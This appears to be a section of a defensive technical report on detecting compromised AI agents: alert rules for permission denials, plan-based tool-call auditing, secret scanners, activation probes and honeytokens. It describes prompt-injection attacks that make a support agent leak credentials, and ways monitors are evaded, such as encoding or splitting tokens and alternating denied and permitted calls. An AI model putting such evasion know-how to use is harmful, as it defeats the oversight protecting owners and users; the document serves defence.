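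A refusal rate also depends on which calls it covers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of the checked actions but only 0.07% of all actions. An owner who applies a rate for checked calls to every call in the log will expect far too many refusals.

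The larger problem is that so few sessions are compromised. The table compares alerting on every denial with using a narrower rule, for a company that runs a million sessions. The 10% is close to Gusto's figure, and all the other inputs are illustrative assumptions.

| | Alert on any denial | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised sessions (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Compromised sessions that trigger an alert (assumed) | 80% | 50% |
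| Other sessions that trigger an alert | 10% (from Gusto) | 0.01% (assumed) |
| Real alerts per million sessions | 80 | 50 |
| False alerts per million sessions | 99,990 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1 in 1,250 | About 1 in 3 |

The narrower rule misses 50 of the 100 compromised sessions instead of 20, but it gives engineers 150 alerts to examine instead of about 100,000. At five minutes each, that is 12.5 hours of work instead of more than 8,000. No security team would examine 100,000 alerts, so in practice the broad rule would probably detect fewer attacks than the narrower one.

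Precision here depends on the ratio between a rule's alert rates in compromised and other sessions. A denial is 8 times as likely in a compromised session as in another (80% against 10%), and the narrower rule is 5,000 times as likely to fire. Since only one session in 10,000 is compromised, a ratio of 8 still leaves precision very low.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the narrower rule fired in 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 0.01%, only about 1 alert in 21 would be real. The share would be the same if the rule still fired in 0.01% of harmless sessions but only 1 session in 100,000 were compromised. Compromise could well be that rare for an agent built on a recent model. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 0.09% of prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, even with no permission checks.

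An owner cannot know what share of sessions are compromised, but can measure how often a rule fires by running it over old logs before switching it on. This takes a lot of past data. Even if the rule never fires in 30,000 past sessions, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fires in less than about 0.01% of sessions.

Detectors that do well in published tests have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined one that ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. Only 7.6% of its alerts were real when 2% of runs were attacks, and only 0.4% were real when 0.1% of runs were attacks. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs but 3.9% against harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the precision of a prompt-injection detector fell from 89% to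 7% when the number of harmless inputs per attack rose from 9 to 999. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know the mix of attacks and harmless inputs used in the test.

### Signals that narrow a rule

A narrower rule alerts on refusals with features that are common in attacks and rare in ordinary work. Five such features are worth recording, although each also has harmless causes.

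Repeated attempts at one goal suggest that something is steering the agent towards it. Automatic retries inflate a raw count of attempts, so the rule should count different methods instead. If the support agent fails to query the credentials table, then tries to export the whole database, then looks for a backup file, it has tried three methods of getting the same data. Harmless agents change methods too. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs on two tasks and found that blocked agents usually built a workaround, for instance by compiling software they could not download. In those runs, the user had set the goal. An alert should therefore concern goals that the task does not explain. A simple rule can approximate this with a list of sensitive targets.

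Refusals involving credential stores should have the highest priority for alerts. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from scanning these stores for usable tokens, printing a live credential into the transcript, or requesting one from a cloud server's internal credential service. Codex's reviewer also blocks probing for credentials. An overeager agent that hits a login error may trigger the same refusal, but an engineer should still look at it because the agent may have found a working credential elsewhere before the refusal.

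An unfamiliar destination matters most when the agent is sending data. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own policy, which lets Codex reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Alerting on every domain missing from an approved list would be too broad, because ordinary programming tasks produce many network refusals. A better test is whether any of an organization's agents has contacted the domain in, say, the past 90 days. The rule can give less weight to downloads but shouldn't ignore them, because an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in the URL it requests.

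If an agent works normally until it reads a web page, then immediately attempts something forbidden, the page may have contained instructions. For the support agent, this timing is a weak signal by itself, since almost everything it does comes after reading a ticket. The signal is much stronger if the refused call contains text from the ticket, such as an email address that appears nowhere in the company's records.

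The same refusal in many sessions usually has a single cause, which may be a missing configuration entry or a poisoned tool description. The target of the refused request is often enough to tell which. Thirty agents that fail to reach the company's own package server probably have a configuration fault, whereas thirty that try to send files to a domain nobody recognises need urgent attention. Checking what changed just before the first refusal, such as a network rule or a tool's version, also helps. Either way, the thirty refusals should produce one alert with a count of thirty.

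Requiring a combination of signals reduces false alerts further, but by less than multiplying their rates would suggest. If 1% of harmless sessions include a refused credential access and 1% include a refused connection to an unfamiliar destination, both would occur in 0.01% of harmless sessions only if they were independent. An unusual but legitimate job, such as moving a service to a new supplier, can easily cause both, so the owner should measure how often they occur together.

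For the support agent, a first rule could raise an immediate alert when a refused call targets the credentials table or would have sent data to a new domain that appears in the ticket. Other refusals could go into a weekly count, by tool and destination, for whoever maintains the permissions.

### The stop after repeated denials

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. The owner cannot change either threshold. The total count persists for the whole session and resets only when it triggers a pause. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

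If refusals were independent and occurred on 0.4% of calls, only about 6 in a million 100-call sessions would contain three in a row. When such a run does occur, the refusals almost certainly share a cause. That cause is usually harmless. Anthropic advises that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Three refusals in a row are therefore a reliable sign that something needs fixing, but they are weak evidence of an attack unless the refused calls also involve a credential store or a strange destination.

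The pause leaves the decision to a person, and the August study suggests that people make such decisions poorly. A user may read a prompt more carefully after a series of blocks, but the study did not test this. The alert could help by showing the user the earlier refusals and the content that preceded them.

Unattended runs may not pause at all. In March, Anthropic's design ended such a run when it reached a threshold. According to the current documentation, a non-interactive run that cannot ask for permission continues after Claude Code refuses an action. An owner who relies on the old behaviour would have nothing to stop the sessions that nobody is watching. These sessions need an outside rule that counts denials and ends the run or calls an engineer.

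Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten among the last fifty reviews. Any other outcome resets the consecutive count, so an agent that alternates denied and permitted requests can avoid the first limit. The second limit is meant to catch that pattern, so a similar rule should include both limits.

### Checking calls against a plan

The signals above describe what attacks tend to look like. A different approach is to write down what the task requires and flag everything else. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, built an audit that does this in two steps:

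1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools. It produces an intent graph, a plan that lists the steps of the task, the tools each step may use, any argument values the request determines, and which steps must come before others.
2. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the graph. It flags a call if the tool is not in the plan, an earlier step is incomplete or an argument falls outside the permitted values. A check typically takes about six millionths of a second.

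In one test, a user asked who was attending a networking event and what their email addresses were. Before the agent opened the calendar, the model wrote a plan containing only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description included a hidden instruction to email an attacker, but the plan was already written, so the instruction could not change it. The unprotected agent followed the instruction, whereas the audit blocked the email because sending one was not in the plan.

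Shavit tested the audit on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. The audit did not run alongside a live agent. Shavit replayed the logs of a 2024 model, GPT-4o, and counted an attack as stopped if the audit would have flagged its first malicious call. On 76 tasks held back for testing, the results were as follows:

| Checks applied | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged |
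|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Permitted tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Permitted tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of permitted tools stops most of the attacks. Each further check stops a few more but also flags many more harmless tasks, mostly because the plan is incomplete or the agent does things in a different order.

Shavit reduced the false alarms in two ways. First, he let the agent look up the user's own data without any check, reasoning that an injected lookup does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. The audit still covered web page fetches, because a web address can carry data out. Second, he had a reasoning model review the remaining flags. The model was given the request, the plan and the earlier calls but not the tools' outputs, so hidden instructions in a document could not reach it directly.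 With both changes and no check on order, the audit flagged 21.1% of harmless tasks, and 5.3% of attacks still reached a harmful step. The reviewing model cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

Even this version would be unusable as an alert. If one task in 10,000 contained an attack, only about one in 2,400 flagged tasks would contain one, which is worse than alerting on every auto mode denial under the earlier assumptions. The plan is more useful for ranking refusals alongside other signals, so that a refused call to a credential store ranks higher when the task gave the agent no reason to access it.

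Shavit also compared the audit with detectors that learn a user's habits, such as which tools they use and how quickly. With each method set to flag 5% of harmless events, the audit caught 76% of the malicious calls in hijacked sessions, compared with 7% to 12% for the habit-based detectors. The audit did no better than chance when another person took over the session, because the plans were then generated from the intruder's own requests. Detecting stolen accounts would therefore require another method.

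The attack results may not carry over to current agents. In a small live trial with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 injections even without the audit, so the audit had nothing to stop. Replaying logs also assumes that a blocked agent gives up, and Shavit did not test attackers who knew about the audit.

The support agent has a problem that does not arise in these tests. The audit assumes the user's request can be trusted, but a support ticket is both the request and the possible source of the attack. A model that wrote the plan from a hostile ticket might include reading the credentials table as a legitimate step. The owner would have to write the plans in advance, for example one for invoice questions and another for refunds, and use the ticket only to select between them.

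## Scanning for credentials and choosing where to scan

If the support agent's database account is allowed to read the credentials table, the log won't show a denial, but a secrets scanner may still detect the chat token as it enters a reply. The owner has to decide how the scanner will recognise credentials and where it will run.

### Known formats and checksums

Many services issue credentials in a fixed format, so a scanner can find them with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. GitHub used to issue tokens of 40 hexadecimal characters, which looked the same as the hashes that identify commits. In 2021 it switched to tokens that begin with a prefix for their type, such as `ghp_` for a personal access token. Hashes never contain an underscore, so none can match the prefix. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring its scanner's false positive rate down to 0.5%.

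The last six characters of GitHub's 2021 tokens are a checksum, a value computed from the rest of the token. A scanner can recompute it and discard any string that doesn't match, without contacting GitHub. The checksum has 32 bits, so an invented token with the right prefix would pass by chance less than once in four billion tries. But the Apache Software Foundation's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ* indicates that GitHub's later tokens lack this checksum, so a scanner that required it might discard real tokens.

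A pattern must also match where the credential ends, and scanners often get this wrong. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed the same credentials in different surroundings and ran three scanners over them. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a widely used open-source scanner, found an Amazon access key in quotation marks but missed it when a comma, closing parenthesis or ampersand followed it. The patterns for six of the nine credential types it could detect had this fault because they accepted only a short list of following characters. The ampersand matters most for agents because attackers may well inject instructions to put a token in a URL, where ampersands separate the parameters.

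Mishra's scanner, GitHub Autopilot, missed SendGrid keys that ended in a hyphen, which is about one key in 64. The first fix caught those keys but made the scanner miss keys immediately followed by a hyphen. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) describes live credentials on GitHub that scanners similarly missed because of rules meant to reduce false positives.

An owner can test for such faults by planting a fake token in the kinds of text the agent produces, such as web addresses, shell commands and chat messages. The surrounding words should be neutral. Mishra first stored each test credential in a variable called SECRET, which triggered a general keyword rule and hid the failure of the specific rules.

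### Randomness

Passwords and internal keys often have no fixed format. For these, many scanners look for strings whose characters seem random, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the string made up of one character, and the sum runs over the different characters in the string. The result is in bits per character. In "changeme", the letter e appears twice and six other letters appear once. Each of the six contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 and the e contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, for a total of 2.75. A string of 20 different characters scores log₂ 20 = 4.32.

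A commit hash is harmless, but it scores almost as high. It uses only 16 different characters, so its score cannot exceed log₂ 16 = 4, and a typical 40-character hash scores about 3.7. A threshold of 3.5 would flag the 20-character string and not "changeme", but it would also flag nearly every commit hash. Raising the threshold to 4 would prevent those false alarms, but the scanner would then miss all of GitHub's old tokens, which had the same form as the hashes.

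The same threshold of 3.5 would miss every password of 11 characters or fewer, however random, because a string of *n* characters cannot score above log₂ *n*. The formula measures how evenly a string uses its characters, not how hard the string is to guess, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet, in order, also score 4.32.

Entropy alone is therefore a poor way to detect credentials in text that contains many identifiers. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which looked for credentials in the code of live websites, lists hashed file names and encoded resources as sources of noise. An agent's tool results also contain session numbers and document IDs. Entropy works better as a filter on strings that a pattern has already matched, where a low score suggests a placeholder. However, this filter would also discard weak but real passwords, such as a database password left at the default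 "changeme".

False alarms also depend on the text being scanned. On harmless strings Mishra assembled for the test, Autopilot raised 17 false alarms and the other two scanners raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, Autopilot raised 10, Gitleaks 61 and TruffleHog 68. Most of the Gitleaks and TruffleHog alarms came from Autopilot's own repository, which contains many fake credentials. On the other three projects, Autopilot raised 10, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27. An owner choosing a scanner would learn more from testing them on a week of the agent's own traffic than from these figures.

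### Context and live checks

The text around a string often shows whether it is a credential. A random string stored under the name `clientSecret` probably is one. But names can mislead, since a field called `tokens_used` usually holds a count of the units of text a model has processed. *Argus* (2025) therefore checks a candidate in three steps, starting with the string itself, then the code next to it, and then how the rest of the project refers to it.

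Some scanners report a credential only when they find a second one with it. In Mishra's tests, TruffleHog never reported an Amazon access key ID that appeared alone but always reported it when the matching secret key was in the same file. This avoids alarms about an identifier that grants no access by itself. However, if an agent sent the identifier in one message and the secret key in the next, such a scanner would have to examine the two messages together to report them.

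The last step is to check with the issuing service whether the credential works. GitHub tests each of its own tokens with a single request for the name of the token's user. A normal response means the token is active, and an authentication error means it is invalid or revoked. Any other result, such as a rate limit, is inconclusive. GitHub later extended such checks to 45 more token types from over 30 providers (*Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors*, 2025).

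Knowing which credentials still work can shrink a backlog of alerts. When GitHub first scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it got more than 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 of them came from five repositories and were all inactive credentials or test data, which left about 2,000 to investigate.

A live check means logging in with a credential that may belong to somebody else, so GitHub consulted its privacy and legal teams even about read-only checks. An owner looking for a compromised agent should keep the alert even when the login fails. A revoked token in the support agent's reply doesn't need urgent replacement, but it still shows that the agent disclosed a credential.

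### Agent Audit's three stages

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe a tool that combines several of these methods. Agent Audit examines an agent's code and configuration before deployment, so it finds credentials that developers left in the project. It does not monitor what the agent reads or sends once it is running. Its credential scanner has three stages:

1. More than 40 regular expressions search for key prefixes, database connection strings and JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login tokens.
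2. An entropy test rejects likely placeholders, and a context test rejects code that defines a settings field without containing a credential.
3. The scanner lowers its confidence in any match from a test or example file.

The tool gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. It labels findings that score at least 0.92 "BLOCK", at least 0.60 "WARN" and at least 0.30 "INFO", and suppresses the rest. If an engineer had pasted the live chat token into a test file, the first two stages would keep the match, but the third would lower its score, perhaps changing its label from "BLOCK" to "WARN". GitHub's 18,000 inactive alerts suggest that lowering the score is right for most credentials in test files, but it would be wrong for this token because it is live.

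Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a benchmark of 22 samples and raised six false alarms. Only 12 of the 42 flaws involved credentials, and one of the two flaws the tool missed was a credential in a Markdown document. All six false alarms came from rules about MCP configuration. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and 12 cases are too few to estimate how many credentials the scanner would find in another company's code.

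### GitHub's second check by a language model

GitHub uses patterns to detect credentials with a recognisable structure and a language model to detect the rest, mainly passwords. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, regular expressions had produced too much noise on passwords. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) explains that the model reads the surrounding code. Its alerts were still less precise than those from patterns, so a second model, which GitHub reported on in June 2026, verifies each candidate.

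The verifier receives a short summary of how the file uses the value, which GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* found more useful than the entire file. The value is probably a credential if the code assigns it to a variable and later passes that variable into an authentication header, but probably not if it is a random identifier that the code never uses to log in.

The verifier removed 75.76% of the false alarms in a set confirmed by customers, above the target of 65%. GitHub gives the size of the set as "hundreds" in the text and 1,500 in a caption. Because the set contained only false alarms, the test did not measure how many real credentials the verifier would dismiss.

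In August, GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* reported a 95% reduction on an offline dataset. This time GitHub also measured recall and rejected any version whose recall fell below a limit set in advance, although it published neither the limit nor the recall. The article describes two problems that anyone copying the method would face:

- An alert that a developer dismissed may have been real. The developer may have replaced the credential already, or just needed to clear the alert to continue working.
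- The model sometimes judged the wrong string, for instance a nearby variable called `example_token` instead of the value in question.

A later GitHub classifier cut median scan time by 86%, which would matter to anyone who wants to scan messages before they are sent.

These results come from code repositories and may not apply to an agent's messages. A chat reply contains no code that uses the token, and an attacker may have influenced the text around it. The attacker could write a ticket that instructs the agent to present the chat token as a sample from the documentation, which is the kind of value GitHub's verifier should dismiss. For replies, it is safer to use a model's classification to rank alerts than to release a message that a pattern match has blocked.

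### Five places to scan

The same scanner can run at different points, with very different results. The table assumes that an outside company hosts the model.

| Place | What a scan can find | Who may already have the credential | What blocking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results, before the model reads them | Credentials in database rows, files and program output | The tool's operator and anyone who can read its logs | The agent may lose data it needs |
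| Tool-call arguments | Credentials the agent is about to send to a tool | Also the model's provider and readers of the conversation log | Calls that legitimately carry a credential fail |
| Replies | Credentials about to reach a user | The same as for arguments | Users wait for the scan and may get no answer |
| Logs and traces | Credentials from any recorded step, including debug output | Everyone with access to the log, and possibly the attacker | The agent loses nothing, but investigators lose any detail the filter removes |
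| Commits and public posts | Credentials in code or text for publication | Before publication, the author and their tools; afterwards, anyone | The author has to remove the credential or justify it |

In the ticket attack, the harness could first scan for credentials when the database returns the rows of the credentials table. It could replace the chat token with a marker such as "[credential removed]" before passing the rows to the model. Nothing the model writes afterwards could contain the token. The agent would keep working, because the harness holds its own copy of the token and attaches it to calls to the chat service.

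False alarms at this point can go unnoticed. If the scanner mistook an order reference for a credential, the agent would answer the customer without it, and people might not realise why the answer was poor. Replacing only the matched string does less damage than rejecting the whole result. Real credentials in tool results are weak evidence of an attack. GitHub found that customers sometimes include tokens in support tickets, so a scan of incoming tickets will mostly find tokens that customers carelessly included. A token from the credentials table, however, deserves an alert because no support task requires one.

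The agent next calls the chat service with its draft reply as the argument. Scanning the draft is the last chance to keep the token from the attacker. It also covers credentials from sources the owner did not think to scan, such as an attachment. The harness can search the draft for the exact tokens it holds, which should cause almost no false alarms. It also needs patterns to find the other credentials in the table.

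Some agents have to send credentials, for instance when they set up a new service and store its key. The owner can allow a specific credential to be sent to a specific destination and block it everywhere else. The support agent never has to send a credential to a customer, so it needs no exceptions.

The support agent posts replies through a tool, so one scan covers both its tool arguments and its replies. An assistant that writes directly to a user's screen needs a separate scan for replies. If it displays text as the model produces it, the user could see part of a credential before the scanner has enough text to match. The application can hold back the most recent text until the scanner has checked it, which adds a short delay.

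*PRISM* (2026) looks for secrets while the model is generating the reply. One of its signals is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token (here a unit of text). When a model copies a string from its context, it usually assigns nearly all the probability to one next token, so this entropy tends to be low even if the string looks random. *PRISM* combines this with other signals, including credential patterns and overlap with the source text. The owner needs access to the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide.

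Scanning the logs happens too late to stop a reply that contains a token, but it may reveal leaks that never appeared in a reply, such as a tool that prints its settings when it starts. The scan also has to cover copies and backups of the logs, since an attacker could steal the token from any of them.

The support agent publishes no code, but an engineer investigating it could leak a token by pasting the hostile ticket and the agent's reply into a public bug report. To prevent this kind of leak during its own clean-up, GitHub's security team removed credentials from reports before passing them on. A check before publication can catch the token. Once the report is public, the owner should assume that someone has copied the token, and should revoke it.

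An owner with time to build only one of these scans should probably start with outgoing arguments and replies, because scanning there covers the most sources and interrupts the least legitimate work. Redacting tool results comes next, starting with the tools that can reach credentials. Neither scan reliably stops a token that the agent encodes or sends a few characters at a time.

### GitHub's MCP server

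GitHub runs a hosted MCP server through which agents can read and change repositories. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the input of every tool call involving a public repository on this server. If the scan finds a credential, the server blocks the call and returns an explanation with a link for bypassing the block. GitHub introduced the scanning partly to defend against prompt injection through public issues and comments. If the support company handled its tickets as public GitHub issues, the server could block the comment containing the chat token.

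The block works only for credentials the scanner recognises. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists, for each type of token, whether GitHub blocks it, whether GitHub can check that it works, and whether GitHub recognises it in Base64, a common encoding. An owner should check this list for the tokens their agent can reach. GitHub warns that the feature does not stop leaks of other data or leaks through channels it does not scan, so it would not block the four thousand home addresses.

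According to its current documentation, GitHub now also blocks secrets in AI-generated responses and covers private repositories that have its paid Advanced Security product. This protection is on by default, even in repositories where push protection, GitHub's usual block on uploading secrets, is off. Users can bypass a block only if push protection is on for the repository or for their own account.

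A bypass is useful when the string is a fake credential for a test. But it also leaves the decision with a user who may be in a hurry, and Anthropic's study of permission prompts showed how often people approve dangerous actions. The owner should count and review bypasses.

The server also offers a scan that the agent runs on request. GitHub released it in public preview in March 2026 (GitHub, 2026) and made it generally available in May. The agent sends its code changes to GitHub's scanning engine, which returns the type of each secret, its file and line, and advice on fixing it. A developer can then remove a key before committing the code.

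The scan does much less to reveal a compromised agent, because it runs only when the user or the agent requests it, and a hijacked agent has no reason to do so. The findings appear only in the agent's chat for the current session. GitHub does not keep them as alerts, so they don't appear on the repository's security page or in the alert interface that monitoring systems query. GitHub advises treating the scan as a safety check before a commit and "not as a system of record". An owner who wants a history has to save the results from the harness.

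The default tools do not include the scan, so the developer must enable a group of tools called `secret_protection` and also add the scanning tool by name, because GitHub currently keeps that tool in a different group. The scan works only through GitHub's hosted server, and private repositories need a paid licence. According to GitHub's May announcement, the scan follows push protection settings made for a repository or an organisation, but according to the documentation, it ignores the repository's settings. A team that relies on a rule for one repository should test that rule with a fake token.

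### Where credentials leak in practice

Two large studies of agent add-ons found that most leaks begin with a developer printing a credential while debugging. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226 for signs of credential handling. They then ran 3,156 suspicious skills with uniquely marked fake credentials and tracked where the markers appeared. They ran each one three times normally and three times with a prompt injection in the content it read.

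The study confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1%), with 1,708 separate issues among them. Of these skills, 437 leaked credentials through negligence and 83 were malicious. The study attributes 73.5% of the issues to debug logging, but that percentage excludes the malicious skills. Debug logging accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues caused by negligence, which is 59% of all 1,708. The debug logging category also includes some credentials exposed in responses from other services.

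Printing a credential is riskier in a skill than in an ordinary program, because agent software usually copies whatever a script prints into the model's context. An attacker then only needs to get the agent to repeat the credential. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access tokens. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from a script's output, the first of the five places to scan, before the model receives it.

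The study's test runs flagged 1,427 skills, but reviewers judged 907 of them harmless because the skill needed to send the credential and had declared that it would. Alerting on every credential that leaves a skill would produce a similar proportion of false alarms, unless the rule also checked the destination.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers without running it. Their tool traced sensitive values through each program and flagged 1,317 servers (12.4%) where such a value could reach a log, an outgoing request or a tool's result. In 1,110 of those, the code printed or logged something like a password or token.

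Besides leaked credentials, the 12.4% includes servers that log personal data such as email addresses and servers that send an API key to the service that issued it, which is how such keys normally work. Including these last servers changes the total little, since only 43 servers triggered the rule that covers them. The researchers checked 200 flagged servers by hand and found 8 false positives. They also report no missed leaks, but checking only flagged servers could not have revealed any.

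The printed credentials end up in different places in the two studies. A skill's output usually goes to the model, so a scan of tool results can catch credentials printed there. An MCP server often writes to a log on the machine where it runs, and that log may never pass through the harness. At the support company, the database server could write the chat token to its own log every day while the scans of tool results, arguments and replies found nothing. The owner has to scan that log separately and, if a supplier runs the server, ask the supplier what it records.

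## Leaks that scanners miss and the use of planted credentials

A scanner can find a credential when it appears whole and in its usual form in text the scanner reads. An attacker who controls an agent's instructions can often make one of these conditions fail, and sometimes one fails by accident.

### Why text matching fails

A model can rewrite a string as easily as it can copy it. If a hostile ticket contains a request for the chat token in another form, the reply may contain the same information without the same characters. A scanner can undo common encodings before it searches, but only those it has been set up to handle. In tests reported in *PRISM*, one ordinary scanner found 99% of unaltered credentials but only 4% after a small formatting change.

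An agent can also leak a token in pieces over several replies, so that no single reply contains anything that resembles a credential. Joining the replies before scanning helps in the simplest cases, but other text usually separates the pieces, and the attacker can continue in a new conversation.

Finally, the token may leave through a channel that nobody scans, such as the hostile translation tool's own network connection or a log on a supplier's server. Better matching cannot help there, so the owner needs evidence from another source, such as the service that the stolen token gives access to.

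### Detecting a leak inside the model

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype with three detectors. One reads the model's internal state before it replies, one searches replies for planted credentials, and one adds up leakage over a whole conversation. They tested the prototype on four small open models: Qwen-2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

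The first detector is an activation probe. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The probe uses them in three steps:

1. It records activations from the later layers at the end of the prompt, after both the credentials and the user's message. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the credential itself cannot reflect a request that comes later.
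2. It measures how far these activations are from those for 500 harmless prompts.
3. A small neural network uses the distances to judge whether the model is about to draw on a credential.

The probe does not depend on the wording of the reply, so disguising the credential should not defeat it. In a separate set of attacks, where the attacker asked for disguised credentials, the probe's results stayed stable while the text detectors' results worsened.

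The main test used single messages from four public attack collections (TensorTrust, InjecAgent, BIPIA and AgentDojo), leaving out those used to train the probe. It measured false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the results for the larger Qwen model. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

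| Detector | AUROC | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate matching | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

The comparison may overstate the probe's advantage, because the task was to separate credential-seeking prompts from harmless ones, and a scanner that checks replies can't detect an attack the model ignores. The probe also did worse in a second test on a mixture of the public collections, detecting 88% of attacks by itself. The full prototype detected 94%, with a false positive rate of 1.8%, but only 71% without the probe. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, the probe's 1.5% false positive rate would mean that only about 1 in 150 of its alerts was real.

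To test detection of gradual leaks, the researchers wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a secret. Substring matching detected none of these conversations. A honeytoken baseline, which relies on planted credentials, detected 6%, and LlamaGuard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%. The cumulative leakage score detected 90%, typically around the ninth turn, with no false blocks.

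A trained model computes this score by comparing each reply with the real secrets and with 16 false alternatives. A reply that fits the real secrets better adds more bits to the score. The prototype blocks the conversation when the score reaches a limit, set at 10 bits in this test. A single reply can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, so reaching the limit takes at least three turns, even if the agent discloses an entire token in the first. In the five conversations that the score missed, the attacks came early and the conversation ended before the score reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the score by starting a new conversation, unless the owner stores the score across sessions.

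The 90% figure comes from only 50 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 96%. Real attackers may also behave differently from the researchers' scripts. The probe needs access to activations, which companies that host closed models generally do not provide, and nobody has tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

The prototype also does not check the support agent's replies, because the agent sends them as arguments to the chat service and the prototype does not examine tool-call arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the planted-credential search and the leakage score to arguments before each call runs.

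### PRISM's recall and its zero leak rate

For each token of text the model writes, *PRISM* combines up to 16 signals into a risk score between 0 and 1. It masks the token if the score reaches 0.30 and stops the reply if the score reaches 0.60.

The test consisted of 2,000 artificial tasks covering 13 types of attack. Four small open models worked in sequence as planner, researcher, coder and executor, each receiving everything the earlier ones had written. Their simulated company files contained 40 secrets. At least one secret leaked in 71.2% of tasks without a defence and in none with PRISM. PRISM's reported precision was 1.000 and its recall 0.712, for an F1 of 0.832. The best competing method, a classifier trained to mark sensitive text, let secrets leak in 15.0% of tasks.

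A recall of 0.712 would normally mean that PRISM missed 29% of leaks, which is hard to reconcile with a leak rate of zero. The paper offers two explanations:

- Recall counts suspicious passages, while the leak rate counts tasks in which a complete secret reaches the final output. PRISM could miss a passage and still prevent the leak by masking part of the secret or stopping the reply.
- Recall is the share of leaking tasks in which the monitor triggered before a final check of the finished text. This would require the final check to catch the rest, but the paper also reports that removing that check changed nothing.

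The recall figure also equals the share of tasks that leaked without a defence, so it may not measure recall. The perfect precision is doubtful too, because nearly a third of the tasks without a leak scored above the threshold for stopping a reply, and precision on a separate set of 200 tasks was 0.864.

The zero leak rate is easier to interpret, but the test counted a leak only when a complete secret appeared character for character in the final output. It would miss an encoded secret, or one with a single masked token even if an attacker could work out the rest. An owner with a list of their secrets could also reach zero on this measure by searching each finished reply for them. PRISM would be more useful for secrets that nobody has listed, and for stopping a secret before it spreads from one agent to the next. In a smaller test, secrets leaked in 1.4% of tasks with a version of PRISM that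 used only the text, without the model's token probabilities.

### Planting a honeytoken

A honeytoken is a fake credential that an owner plants so that its appearance or use reveals an intruder. The support company could add one to its credentials table as follows:

1. Create a working key for a cloud service and attach a policy that denies every request. The service will still log each attempt to use it.
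2. Name the key in the same style as the real entries around it.
3. Put it in the credentials table.
4. Set an alert for any attempt to use the key, and add the exact string to the scanners that check the agent's tool results and replies.
5. Use the key once to check that the alert reaches an engineer.

An attacker may recognise a decoy with a generic name. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a generator that builds the company's own domain and service names into each decoy. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported rise in "human acceptance" from 6.2% to 100% comes from a formula that rewards company-specific words, and no people judged the decoys.

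Placement matters at least as much. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let a small model attack a test service that exposed a real key on a debugging page. The model used that key and never opened the decoy files elsewhere on the service. In a later experiment with another small model, Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a decoy. The attacker used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions, and the gateway then cut off its access. The attacker never reached the protected records in those 20 sessions, but it also never reached them in 20 others where Ghifiardi had removed the page, so the decoy helped with detection but had no measurable effect on prevention.

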